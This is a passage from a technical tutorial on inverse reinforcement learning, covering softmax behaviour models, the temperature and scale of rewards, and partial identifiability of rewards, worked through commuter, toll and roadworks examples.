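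In the simplest case, the optimal expert takes one action and a suboptimal expert takes another. The first action is then at least as good as the second, and better by at most ξ, the bound on the suboptimal expert's loss. Suppose one of the commuter's neighbours is optimal and always takes A, while another always takes B and loses at most 0.6 a day. A is then better than B by at most 0.6, so a toll of 1 on A would make B the best route for all of them. The commuter, who uses both routes, could not stand in for the optimal neighbour, because an optimal commuter would use both only if they were equally good.

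A suboptimal expert gives information only about actions that the optimal expert avoids. The cap on how bad such an action can be is ξ divided by the product of the expected discounted number of visits to the state and the probability that the suboptimal expert takes the action there. If the second neighbour took B on only half the days, the cap would double to 1.2, and the analyst could no longer tell whether the toll outweighs the preference.

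Poiani and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, their method recovers the set of fitting rewards to any chosen accuracy with any chosen probability. The method needs more samples when the suboptimal experts choose more randomly. It assumes that the analyst can ask for every expert's action in any state, which is rarely possible with a record of ordinary behaviour.

### No optimal expert at all

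*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. The analyst sets an upper bound on each demonstrator's loss and keeps only the rewards that satisfy every bound. Suppose the commuter, who takes A on 70% of days, loses at most 0.3 a day on average. A is then better than B by at most 1. A colleague with the same preferences takes A on 20% of days and loses at most 0.4, which lowers A's maximum advantage to 0.5. It follows that B is the best route after the toll, although neither commuter is optimal.

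Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of rewards, but a bound that is too low may exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues measure what remains by the largest loss that truly optimal behaviour would incur under any reward still in the set. They prove two upper limits on this loss. The first is small when some blend of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to optimal and the declared bounds are small. The second can be small even if every demonstrator is poor, provided that for each seriously wrong reward some demonstrator's bound helps to exclude it, which requires bounds close to the demonstrators' actual losses. A constant reward still remains in the set, so the method picks the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform some baseline policy, such as acting at random.

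They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals as shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew only one portal. The optimal policy's loss under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20, while a maximum entropy method's loss barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second experiment, they trained a small language model to judge arithmetic done with five tools, using demonstrators who each knew one tool. With all five demonstrators, the trained model preferred the optimal answer to a slightly flawed one 75% of the time. The maximum entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than chance.

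Kim and colleagues attribute maximum entropy's poor performance to its tendency to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often. This is a flaw when the goal is to find the best route through the grid, but less clearly one when the goal is to predict what the demonstrators will do. A demonstrator who knows about only one portal walks past the other 19. An analyst who plans with a nearly perfect reward will wrongly predict that this person uses all the helpful portals, because the plan assumes knowledge the person lacks.

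The bounds are also hard to obtain. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown bounds by starting with loose values and tightening them while checking the results. In the commuter example, though, the bound was the only information about the size of the preference, and doubling it would have doubled the largest toll the commuter might accept. Checking a tuned bound would require observing the commuter under different tolls.

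Even if the analyst knew the exact difference in reward between the routes, a forecast that assumes optimal behaviour would leave out the commuter's mistakes. Suppose route A is better by exactly 0.5 before the toll, and route B is better by 0.5 after it. An optimal commuter would then never take A, so the analyst would forecast A on 0% of days. If the real commuter still takes the worse route on 30% of days, the correct forecast for A is 30%. To predict that, the analyst needs a behaviour model that assigns a probability to mistakes.

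## Assuming a softmax agent

The softmax policy is the most common behaviour model that gives mistakes a probability. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/T)

The sum covers every action a′ available in s, and T is the temperature. (Many papers write β for 1/T.) Dividing one action's probability by another's gives the odds between them:

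π(a | s) / π(b | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]/T)

The odds of the agent choosing action a over action b depend only on the temperature and the gap between their Q-values. If a's Q-value is 1 higher than b's, the agent takes a 2.7 times as often as b at a temperature of 1, 55 times as often at 0.25, and 1.1 times as often at 10.

### Where the formula comes from

Researchers have derived this formula in several ways, which differ in what they take the randomness to be.

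One derivation uses entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over the actions. Suppose an agent maximises its average Q-value plus T times its policy's entropy, giving up some reward for more varied choices. At the maximum, it cannot gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another, so Q(a) − T log π(a) must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives the softmax formula.

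The entropy can also express the analyst's caution, as in the maximum entropy methods. Gleave and Toyer show how these methods lead to softmax. Matching each feature total to the record requires a multiplier, and the multipliers act as reward weights. This derivation is not evidence that the agent chooses by softmax. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason for people to care about the entropy of their own policies. They mention a model by the economists Matějka and McKay in which entropy represents the effort of gathering information before choosing, but that model covers a single decision, not a sequence.

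Rust's hidden payoff shocks produce the softmax formula even if the agent has no taste for variety. The shocks must follow the extreme value distribution, be independent across actions, and share one scale, which equals T. The temperature therefore measures how much payoffs vary for reasons the observer can't see. The shocks must also be independent from one step to the next, and a week-long road closure that the observer doesn't know about would violate this. Rawat and Rust call these assumptions restrictive and explain that economists adopted them largely for ease of computation, since normally distributed shocks give no such formula.

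The newest derivation starts from axioms. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, requires that better actions be more probable and that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values, whatever other options there are. Economists call the second requirement independence of irrelevant alternatives. Let ψ(d) be the odds when the difference is d. With three actions, the odds of a against c equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c, so

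ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂)

The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, which give softmax. The argument needs at least three actions, so it does not show that a commuter choosing between two routes must follow softmax. Pitis also offers the axioms as a guide to how an artificial agent should choose, and does not claim that people obey them.

### The commuter under softmax

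Unlike the optimal model, softmax gives every action some probability, so no single action can rule out a reward. The frequencies of actions also indicate how strong the agent's preferences are. In the earlier example with 1,000 states, the inferred value of the agent's usual action was zero under the optimal model because of a single exception. With softmax at a temperature of 0.1, the best-fitting value is 0.1 × ln 999, or about 0.69.

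At a temperature of 1, the commuter's 70:30 record implies that route A is better than route B by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A toll of 1 on route A makes it worse than B by 0.15, so the forecast for A falls to 46%. A toll of 0.01 lowers the forecast only from 70% to 69.8%, whereas under the optimal model it fell to zero.

The temperature of 1 was arbitrary. At a temperature of 2, the same record implies a gap of 1.69, and the forecast after the toll is 59%. A toll multiplies the odds of taking A by exp(−toll/T), so the same toll lowers the odds less at a higher temperature.

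| Temperature | How much better A is | Forecast for A, toll of 0.01 | Forecast for A, toll of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 68% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 70% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 70% | 46% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 70% | 59% |
| 10 | 8.47 | 70% | 68% |

Every row reproduces the 70:30 record exactly. The choice of temperature matters more here than sampling error or the shape of the shocks. If the record covers 100 days and the temperature is 1, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.42 to 1.27, which gives forecasts between 36% and 57%. Replacing the extreme value shocks with normal shocks of the same spread moves the forecast from 46% to 49%.

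All these forecasts assume that the commuter weighs the routes afresh each day. Suppose instead that the commuter takes B every Monday and every other Thursday from habit. B's share is still 30% of workdays, so a softmax model fits the overall frequencies perfectly. But the toll doesn't change the habit, and the commuter still uses A on 70% of days. The softmax forecast was poor even before the toll, because it put the chance of B at 30% on Mondays, when the commuter always takes it. An analyst could notice this by comparing the days of the week, but not from the totals alone.

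Assuming softmax also causes problems when the agent never takes one of the actions. If the commuter had used A on all 100 days, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and no toll could change the forecast. The analyst needs a prior or a penalty on large rewards to keep the gap finite, and that choice determines how large a toll must be before the forecast has the commuter switching.

### Temperature and the scale of rewards

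The softmax policy depends only on the ratio Q/T. Doubling every reward and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged, so observed choices cannot determine the reward scale and the temperature separately. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right temperature is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the rewards.

This is harmless for many forecasts. If a road closes or jams become more common, the analyst can set the temperature to 1, fit all the rewards on that scale and plan again. Setting it to 10 would multiply every fitted reward by 10 and give the same forecast. The scale matters when the analyst adds a quantity measured in an outside unit, such as the toll. It also matters when the temperature changes but the preferences do not, for example because the agent is tired, or when the analyst compares people. A commuter who takes A on 90% of days may like it more than one who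 takes it on 70%, or may choose less randomly.

Past variation in a price can determine the scale. Suppose the city once charged 0.5 for route A and the commuter's use of it fell from 70% to 60%. The log-odds of choosing A fell from 0.85 to 0.41, so the temperature is 0.5/0.44, or about 1.13 in units of the toll. A toll of 1 should then reduce the commuter's use of A to 49%.

The problem gets worse if the temperature can vary from state to state. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes such a model because people find some situations harder than others. Suppose a driver takes the better road on 90% of visits to a quiet junction but only 60% at a busy one. The roads at the busy junction may differ less in value, or the driver may make more errors there. If the temperature is 1 at both junctions, a toll of 0.5 on the better road at the busy junction cuts its use to 48%.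 If instead the roads differ by the same amount at both junctions and only the temperature at the busy one is higher, the same toll cuts its use to 58%. Lerner notes that one person's data cannot distinguish the two explanations, and suggests pooling data from several people who share a goal but make mistakes in different places. Lerner describes experiments to test this on people playing a cooking game, but did not run them.

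### Two kinds of softmax agent

In a problem with several steps, the analyst must also decide what the agent expects of its own later choices. Lazzati and Metelli describe the two standard answers, which both use the softmax formula and the Bellman equation but value the next state differently.

In Bayesian IRL, the next state is worth as much as its best action:

V(s′) = max Q(s′, a′)

The agent chooses randomly now but plans as if it will choose perfectly later. In maximum causal entropy IRL, the value also counts the randomness of later choices:

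V(s′) = T log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/T)

This value is never below the maximum and can exceed it by up to T log n, where n is the number of actions. In Rust's version, the extra value makes sense because an agent with several similar options can wait for the shocks and take whichever turns out best. In the entropy version, the extra value is the bonus for variety. Pitis derives it from a further axiom, under which an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action disappeared. Pitis calls this a strong assumption and says much of the proof relies on it.

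Suppose an agent can go left, to a single outcome, or right, to a choice between two outcomes. All three outcomes are equally good, the temperature is 1 and there is no discounting. In the Bayesian model, left and right have the same Q-value, so the analyst forecasts that the agent will go right 50% of the time. In the causal entropy model, the second choice adds ln 2 to the value of going right, which doubles the odds and raises the forecast to 67%.

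Now suppose that the rewards are unknown and the agent goes right 50% of the time. Both models can fit this behavior perfectly, but with different rewards. An analyst using the Bayesian model infers that all three outcomes are equally good. An analyst using the causal entropy model infers that each outcome on the right is worse than the left one by ln 2, because the agent would otherwise go right more often. If one of the right-hand outcomes is then removed, the Bayesian model still predicts that the agent will go right 50% of the time, while the causal entropy model predicts 33%.

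Neither model describes an agent that knows it will make mistakes later. Suppose that left leads to an outcome worth 0, and right leads to a choice between outcomes worth 0 and −1. An agent that chooses by softmax at a temperature of 1 will pick the worse outcome 27% of the time. If it allows for this, it values going right at −0.27, the average of what it will get there, and goes right 43% of the time. Under the Bayesian model, going right is worth 0 and the forecast is 50%, while under the causal entropy model the figures are 0.31 and 58%. Adding the worse option can therefore make going right more attractive, less attractive or no different, depending on why the agent is random.

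In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. The driver first chooses between route 3 and a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. A Bayesian-style model gives route 3 a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, whereas maximum entropy gives each route a third. On the way back from B, the forks come in a different order, so the Bayesian-style probabilities change although the routes are the same. The Bayesian-style model can also make the best route less probable than a worse one. If route 1 is better than the others by 0.4, this model gives it 36% and route 3 40%, while maximum entropy gives route 1 43%.

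Maximum entropy fit the taxi data better than the Bayesian-style model. The average log probability of a recorded route was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the Bayesian-style model, so a typical route was nearly three times as probable under maximum entropy. The comparison covers only one group of drivers on one road network. If routes 1 and 2 differed only in their last block, a driver might well treat them as one route, and the 50:25:25 forecast would then be more accurate.

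### Duplicate options

The axiom behind softmax fails when two options are nearly the same, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. In the usual illustration, a commuter drives on half of all days and takes a red bus on the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Softmax keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one and gives the blue bus the same probability as the red, so each gets a third. The predicted probability of driving falls from 50% to 33%, even though the blue bus offers the commuter nothing new. Most likely, the commuter still drives half the time and takes whichever bus comes first on the other days.

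The same mistake distorts the inferred reward. Suppose both buses already run, and the commuter drives on 50% of days and takes each bus on 25%. An analyst who assumes softmax with a temperature of 1 infers that the reward for driving is 0.69 higher than the reward for taking either bus. If the blue bus stops running, the analyst forecasts that driving will rise to 67%, but the commuter takes the red bus instead and driving stays at 50%.

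In an example from Pitis, a language model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax assigns 91% of the probability to the paraphrases together and 9% to the one distinct answer. The same problem arises when a road map has parallel streets or when an analyst records one manoeuvre as several actions.

Economists deal with this by sorting similar options into groups called nests. In the nested logit model, which Pitis recommends for such cases, the agent chooses between nests by softmax at an outer temperature and within a nest at an inner temperature. The value of a nest follows the same logarithmic formula as before, using the inner temperature. If the bus nest's inner temperature is close to zero, the second bus adds almost nothing and the forecast for driving stays at 50%. If the inner temperature is half the outer one, the forecast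 is 41%. If the two are equal, the model reduces to ordinary softmax and the forecast is 33%. The analyst has to decide which options belong together, and can estimate the inner temperature only if the options or their payoffs change within the record.

In a multi-step model, how the analyst structures the decision can have the same effect. If the commuter first chooses between car and bus and then picks the bus's colour, the Bayesian model keeps the probability of driving at 50%. If all three options appear at once, it gives 33%. Without discounting, the causal entropy model gives 33% either way, because it counts every distinct path.

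A simple check is to compare the odds between two options before and after a third one appears or disappears. If the odds change while the two options' payoffs stay the same, softmax is the wrong model. Duplicates can cause such a change, and so can Thompson sampling, which some learning agents use. These agents draw a random guess about each action's payoff from their current beliefs and take the action with the best guess. In an example by Pitis, such an agent prefers a to b by three to one when those are the only options, but by two to one once c is available.

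### A bias towards gambles

The original maximum entropy method has a further problem in environments where actions have uncertain outcomes. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(R), where R is its total reward. For uncertain environments, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied this by the probability of each transition along the path. Adding up all the paths that begin with action a gives the weight of that action. If the agent has no further choices to make, the weight is

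W(a) = Σ P(path | a) exp(R(path)) = E[exp(R) | a]

The agent takes each action with probability proportional to its weight, so log W(a) plays the part of the Q-value. But the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, which gives

log E[exp(R) | a] ≥ E[R | a]

The two sides are equal only if the reward is certain. Otherwise, the method gives the action a bonus, which is about half the variance of the reward when the uncertainty is small, and so treats the agent as if it liked risk.

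In an example that Gleave and Toyer adapt from Ziebart's thesis, an agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1 or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Without discounting, the safe path has a weight of e, or 2.72. The shortcut has a weight of ½e plus a negligible amount for the bad outcome, or 1.36. The agent is therefore predicted to take the shortcut one time in three, even though the shortcut's average reward is −49.5. In effect, the risk counts as a loss of at most log 2, or 0.69, in reward, however bad the bad outcome is.

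For the driver at the junction, the bias leads an analyst to greatly underestimate the effect of the roadworks. Suppose that the driver follows a softmax policy at a temperature of 1 and the back street is worth −14. The highway's Q-value is −12.7, so the driver takes it on 79% of mornings. Under the 2008 method, the highway is worth −10 + log 0.8, or −10.2, because paths through a jam have almost no weight. To match the 79%, an analyst using this method must infer that the back street is worth −11.5. When roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 0.5, the method's value for the highway falls to −10 + log 0.5, or −10.7, and the analyst forecasts that the driver will still take it on 70% of mornings. The driver actually takes it on 6%. The analyst could not have detected the error from the original record, because the fitted reward reproduced that behaviour exactly.

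The maximum causal entropy method corrects this by averaging the values of the next states instead of their exponentials. In the version by Ziebart and colleagues, an action's value is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here V is the logarithmic formula from the causal entropy model. The agent still gets a bonus for having choices, but no longer for the randomness of the environment. The old and new methods agree in a deterministic environment, so the correction does not affect the taxi results.

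### Which agents fit which model

The Bayesian model suits an agent that has good information about the long-run value of each action but reads that information or carries out its choice imperfectly. An example is a driver who sometimes misreads a navigation screen that shows the shortest remaining time after each possible turn. Those times are calculated as if the driver will make every later turn correctly, and the model calculates the value of an action in the same way.

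The causal entropy model suits a driver who hears fresh traffic reports along the way. For this driver, a road with several later exits is more valuable, because the reports may favour any of them. The model also suits programs trained to maximise reward plus entropy. Rawat and Rust describe one training method, soft Q-learning, which uses the entropy term to keep the program trying every action. If training succeeds, the program's policy matches the model by design, and the temperature is a known setting.

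Other programs explore by a rule that no softmax model fits. An ε-greedy agent takes the best action most of the time and otherwise picks one of the rest at random, however bad it is. Suppose three actions are worth 0, −1 and −10, and the agent takes the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. An analyst who assumes softmax will infer that the second and third actions are equally good. If the best action is removed, the analyst will predict an even split between the remaining two, but the agent will take the second one 90% of the time.

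Knowing where the randomness comes from therefore helps a forecaster more than a longer record of the agent's behavior. Unless the forecaster restricts the possible rewards, the Bayesian and causal entropy models can both exactly fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, each with its own reward. More data from the same environment cannot show which model is right.

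## Finding what the record leaves undetermined

An analyst with the right behaviour model still cannot determine exactly what the agent wants. Even if the analyst knows that the agent follows a softmax policy, knows the temperature, and has watched long enough to know every action's probability, many different reward functions will fit. The feasible set is the set of all reward functions that reproduce the observed policy under the assumed behaviour model. When this set has many members, the reward is non-identifiable, however long the record is.

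A large feasible set does not always spoil a forecast. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare the changes to a reward that leave the data the same with the changes that leave the user's answer the same. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the feasible set gives the same answer. A forecaster therefore needs the rewards to agree only about what the agent will do in the setting of interest. (The set grows further if the analyst also has to work out how the agent makes mistakes.)

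### The feasible set under each behaviour model

For an optimal agent, Ng and Russell's inequalities already describe a feasible set, and it always includes the zero reward. Skalse and colleagues shrink it by assuming that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Any action it never takes must then be strictly worse than the ones it does take. This rules out the zero reward, unless the agent takes every action in every state. To construct a reward in this smaller set, an analyst can choose any value V(s) for each state and a loss L(s, a) for each action, and then set

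r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − L(s, a)

The loss must be zero for the actions the agent takes and can be any positive number for the others. An action's Q-value is then V(s) − L(s, a), so the agent's own actions are the best.

The same formula works for a softmax agent, except that the policy now fixes the losses. In the Bayesian model, the most frequent action in a state is the best one and has a loss of zero. If the agent takes another action a tenth as often, that action's loss is T log 10, or 2.3 at a temperature of 1. In the maximum causal entropy model, an action's loss is −T log π(a | s). Cao and colleagues proved that the feasible set then consists of the rewards

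r(s, a) = T log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every possible choice of V, which here is the value that includes the bonus for later choices. The two softmax sets are the same for a single decision, but they generally differ when one decision leads to another.

An analyst who watches a softmax agent can work out how much worse one action is than another. With an optimal agent, the analyst learns only that the unused actions are worse. In both cases, the values of the states remain unknown.

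### One free number for every state

The odds between two actions of a softmax agent determine the difference between their Q-values, but not the level of either. If the driver at the junction takes the highway on 79% of mornings at a temperature of 1, the highway's Q-value is 1.3 higher than the back street's. The two Q-values could be −12.7 and −14, or −2.7 and −4, because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the probabilities there.

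The missing level matters because the value of one state is part of the Q-values of the actions that lead to it. Cao and colleagues attribute the whole problem to this mixing of immediate and future reward. A driver may choose a road because it is pleasant to drive on or because it leads somewhere good, and we cannot tell which from the choice alone.

With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The k probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. On the map with 1,000 road segments and three turns at the end of each, the analyst has 2,000 equations for 3,000 rewards. If the process never ends, adding the same constant to every reward changes no policy in any environment, so one of the 1,000 undetermined numbers doesn't affect forecasts, but the other 999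 can.

Economists also found that, in their own models, choices alone do not determine preferences. Rawat and Rust credit several earlier works with showing this, including Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

### Potential shaping

An analyst can move from one reward in a softmax feasible set to another by potential shaping. Let Φ(s), the potential, be any function of the state, and define a new reward:

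r_new(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the process ends, Φ must be zero in the final state. To see why the policy stays the same, guess that the new value of each state is V(s) − Φ(s). The Bellman equation then gives

Q_new(s, a) = r_new(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − Φ(s′)]

= r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − Φ(s)

= Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The potentials of the next states cancel, so every Q-value in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s). The value of the state also falls by Φ(s), whether it is computed as the largest Q-value or with the logarithmic formula from the causal entropy model. This confirms the guess, because the Bellman equation has only one solution. The differences between the Q-values in each state have not changed, so the policy is the same under all three behaviour models.

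The driver at the junction shows how this can affect a forecast. The driver's true rewards are −10 for the highway, −14 for the back street, −15 for taking the exit from a jam and −30 for waiting. Let Φ be −15 in the jam and zero everywhere else. The highway leads to a jam with probability 0.2, so its reward changes by 0.9 × 0.2 × (−15) = −2.7 and becomes −12.7. Both rewards in the jam rise by 15, to 0 for the exit and −15 for waiting. The highway's Q-value is −12.7 under both the true and the changed rewards, and in both cases an optimal driver takes the highway and leaves every jam by the exit.

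Roadworks then raise the chance of a jam to 0.5. Under the true reward, the highway's Q-value falls to −16.75 and the driver switches to the back street. Under the shaped reward, a driver who takes the exit gets no penalty for jams, so the highway's Q-value remains −12.7 and the forecast is that the driver stays on the highway.

The forecast is wrong because the shaped reward contains an average from the old environment. The extra penalty of 2.7 is a penalty of 13.5 for entering a jam, multiplied by the old probability of 0.2. If the analyst had attached the 13.5 to the jams, the roadworks would have raised the average penalty to 6.75, giving the highway the correct Q-value of −16.75. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential shaping and proved that this version, in which the potential depends on the state that actually follows, preserves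 the optimal policies under any dynamics. But the driver's behaviour before the roadworks cannot show whether the penalty applies to jams or to every trip on the highway.

Potential shaping does not change how policies rank as long as the environment stays the same. Along any path, each state's potential is added to the total when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the starting state's potential remains. Shaping therefore shifts the total reward of every policy by the same amount. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that all the rewards in a softmax feasible set rank all policies in the same order under the original dynamics and discount factor.

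The feasible set for an optimal agent gives no such guarantee, except in trivial cases. If a driver always takes the highway, some rewards that fit this behavior will rank the back street above a third road, and others will rank it below. A softmax driver would occasionally take the other two roads, and the frequencies would show which was better.

### The observed policy as its own reward

Setting every V(s) to zero in the causal entropy formula leaves a very simple reward:

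r(s, a) = T log π(a | s)

The analyst can calculate it from the action frequencies without solving an MDP. It fits perfectly. If the value of every next state is zero, each Q-value is just T log π(a | s), and the value of the present state is

V(s) = T log Σ exp(log π(a | s)) = T log Σ π(a | s) = T log 1 = 0

which is consistent with the values being zero. Applying the softmax formula to these Q-values gives back the observed policy. The same approach works for the other behaviour models. In the Bayesian model, the analyst subtracts the largest value of T log π(a | s) in each state, so that the best action has a reward of zero. For an optimal agent, a reward of 0 for every action the agent takes and −1 for every other action is enough.

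Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, identify the log-policy reward as the agent's true reward after potential shaping, with the agent's own value function as the potential. They use it in the original environment, where it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. For example, an analyst can work out how much an agent would lose by following someone else's policy without learning the agent's true reward. They warn that these differences are generally no longer correct if the dynamics or the discount factor change.

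For a forecast under new dynamics, the log-policy reward is no better than behaviour cloning. Every state still has a value of zero, so it makes no difference where an action leads. As long as the available actions and the temperature stay the same, planning with this reward and the correct new dynamics returns the old policy, however much the dynamics have changed. Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator. Because this reward fits the record perfectly, a perfect fit is no evidence that a reward will transfer to a new environment.

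### Two doors

In a small example, an agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to room X, which is worth 1, and the right door leads to room Y, which is worth 0. The episode ends when the agent enters either room, and there is no discounting. The agent follows a softmax policy with a temperature of 1, so it goes left with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%.

The log-policy reward gives the left door log 0.73 = −0.31, the right door log 0.27 = −1.31, and both rooms 0. The doors differ by 1, so an agent with this reward also goes left 73% of the time. It likes going left, whereas an agent with the true reward likes room X, but the two behave identically as long as X is on the left.

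Now someone swaps the rooms, and the agent knows it. The left door then leads to the room whose true reward is 0, so the agent goes left only 27% of the time. The log-policy reward doesn't depend on the rooms, so the forecast based on it stays at 73%.

The feasible set also contains rewards that combine the two explanations. If X is worth d more than Y, the left door itself must be worth 1 − d more than the right one to fit the record. After the swap, the advantage of going left is (1 − d) − d, or 1 − 2d.

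| How much more room X is worth | How much more the left door is worth | Forecast for left before the swap | Forecast for left after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 73% | 5% |
| 1 (the true reward) | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 (the log-policy reward) | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| −1 | 2 | 73% | 95% |

The analyst can get any forecast strictly between 0% and 100% by choosing d. Most people would guess that the agent cares about the rooms, and here they would be right. But that guess restricts the reward, and the analyst has to get it from outside the record.

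### Rewards that depend on the next state

So far the reward has depended only on the state and the action, but Skalse and colleagues also let it depend on the next state, written R(s, a, s′). For example, a driver might mind the highway more on days when it leads into a jam. In a fixed environment this adds nothing, because only the average over the possible next states enters the Q-value. But it also means the analyst can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without detectable effect, as long as the average stays the same. They call this change S′-redistribution.

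The highway's reward of −10 could be the same on every trip, or it could be −12 on a clear day and −2 on a day with a jam, since 0.8 × (−12) + 0.2 × (−2) = −10. When the chance of a jam rises to 0.5, the average stays at −10 in the first case but becomes −7 in the second. The later penalty for taking the exit adds −6.75 to both, so the highway's Q-value is −16.75 in the first case and −13.75 in the second. The back street's Q-value is −14, so the driver leaves the highway in the first case and stays on it in the second.

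Skalse and colleagues proved that an analyst can push this as far as desired. Let c be the highway's reward on a clear day and j its reward on a day with a jam. To fit the record, they must satisfy

0.8c + 0.2j = −10

Now choose any target for the highway's average reward during the roadworks, such as 0:

0.5c + 0.5j = 0

These equations have the solution c = −16.7 and j = 16.7. A solution exists for every target because the old and new probabilities differ and each pair sums to 1, so neither equation's left side is a multiple of the other's. The same argument works for any number of outcomes and for every action whose dynamics have changed. The analyst can make any such action optimal in the new environment by setting the target high enough, and this doesn't affect the fit to the old record.

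Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies. They prove that the spread within a feasible set is as large as this measure allows whenever the new dynamics differ from the old, however slightly. However, the rewards that produce the worst cases can be extreme. If the roadworks raised the chance of a jam only from 0.20 to 0.21, an average of 0 would require c = −210 and j = 790, so the driver would have to find entering jams highly rewarding. An analyst who can rule out such rewards has a much better chance of predicting behaviour after a small change than the theorem alone would imply.

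The table shows which reward changes an analyst can detect, assuming the temperature is known and an optimal agent takes all its optimal actions.

| Change to the reward | If the analyst could see the Q-values | From a softmax policy of either kind | From an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving reward between next states, with the same average | Undetectable | Undetectable | Undetectable |
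| Potential shaping | Detectable in general | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Doubling every reward | Detectable | Detectable | Undetectable |
| Making an inferior action even worse | Detectable | Detectable | Undetectable |

The first row is the same in every column because the Q-values contain only averages over next states. Any behaviour model that works from Q-values will likewise miss differences that leave those averages unchanged.

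An analyst can remove this ambiguity by assuming the reward depends only on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues point out that this assumption may be unwarranted. The assumption also leaves the free value for each state in place, which was enough to cause the errors in the roadworks and two-door examples.

### States the agent never visits

The analyst usually sees the agent's path and not its whole policy, so the agent's choices in some states may be unknown. A softmax agent eventually tries every action. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, seeing only its path adds just one further ambiguity, about the rewards in states it cannot reach. In practice, an unlikely action can take a very long time to appear. If the back street's Q-value is 12 below the highway's and the temperature is 1, the driver takes the back street about once in 163,000 mornings, or once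 in 450 years.

An optimal agent may never visit some states that it could easily reach. The rewards there can vary a great deal, as long as they aren't so high that the agent would have gone there. Suppose the back street leads to a fork, where the driver can cross the river by a bridge or a tunnel. The driver always takes the highway, so the analyst can infer that the back-street route has a total reward of at most −12.7, whichever crossing the driver uses. The analyst can't tell from the record which crossing has the higher reward. If the city closes the highway, the driver will take the bridge under some rewards in the feasible set and the tunnel under others.

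In such states, the forecast depends on how the learning method assigns rewards without evidence. Skalse and colleagues note that this happens when the old and new environments let the agent reach very different states. For instance, a method that pulls these rewards towards zero would treat every street the driver has never used as carrying no penalty.

### An unknown discount factor

The analyst has so far known the discount factor, but the observed policy does not determine that either. The log-policy reward makes the value of every state zero, and the discount factor only multiplies those values, so this reward fits the record equally well with any discount factor. A patient agent and an impatient one can also behave identically if they have different rewards.

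For example, an agent can take a payment worth 1 immediately or wait three steps for a larger payment worth R. It follows a softmax policy at a temperature of 1 and chooses each option half the time, so the two options have equal Q-values and γ³R = 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, R is 1.37, and with a discount factor of 0.5, it is 8. Both combinations fit the observed choices perfectly. If the wait is then cut to one step, the later payment's present value is 0.9 × 1.37 = 1.23 in the first case and 0.5 × 8 = 4 in the second. The predicted chance of waiting is 56% in the first case and 95% in the second.

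Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if an analyst infers a reward with one discount factor and plans with another, rewards that fit the record equally well can have different optimal policies, even if the two discount factors are very close. The exception is an environment where the agent's actions don't affect the next state. The commuter's choice between two routes meets this condition, so the forecast about the toll doesn't depend on the commuter's patience.

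Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known, because estimating it from choices requires further assumptions or other information. Rawat and Rust cite one such result, by Abbring and Daljord (2020), which requires restrictions on the rewards and an agent with correct beliefs about the dynamics. An analyst who instead picks a conventional value, such as 0.95, should refit the reward and repeat the forecast with other values, especially if the change being forecast affects how long the agent has to wait for something.

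## Forecasting in a changed environment when many rewards fit

Potential shaping changed the forecast about the roadworks, but it would not change a forecast about a toll. Suppose the city charges 2 units for using the highway and leaves the roads as they are. The highway's Q-value falls from −12.7 to −14.7 under both the driver's true reward and the shaped reward, which includes the average penalty for jams in the highway's own reward. An analyst who cannot tell the two rewards apart therefore still gets this forecast right.

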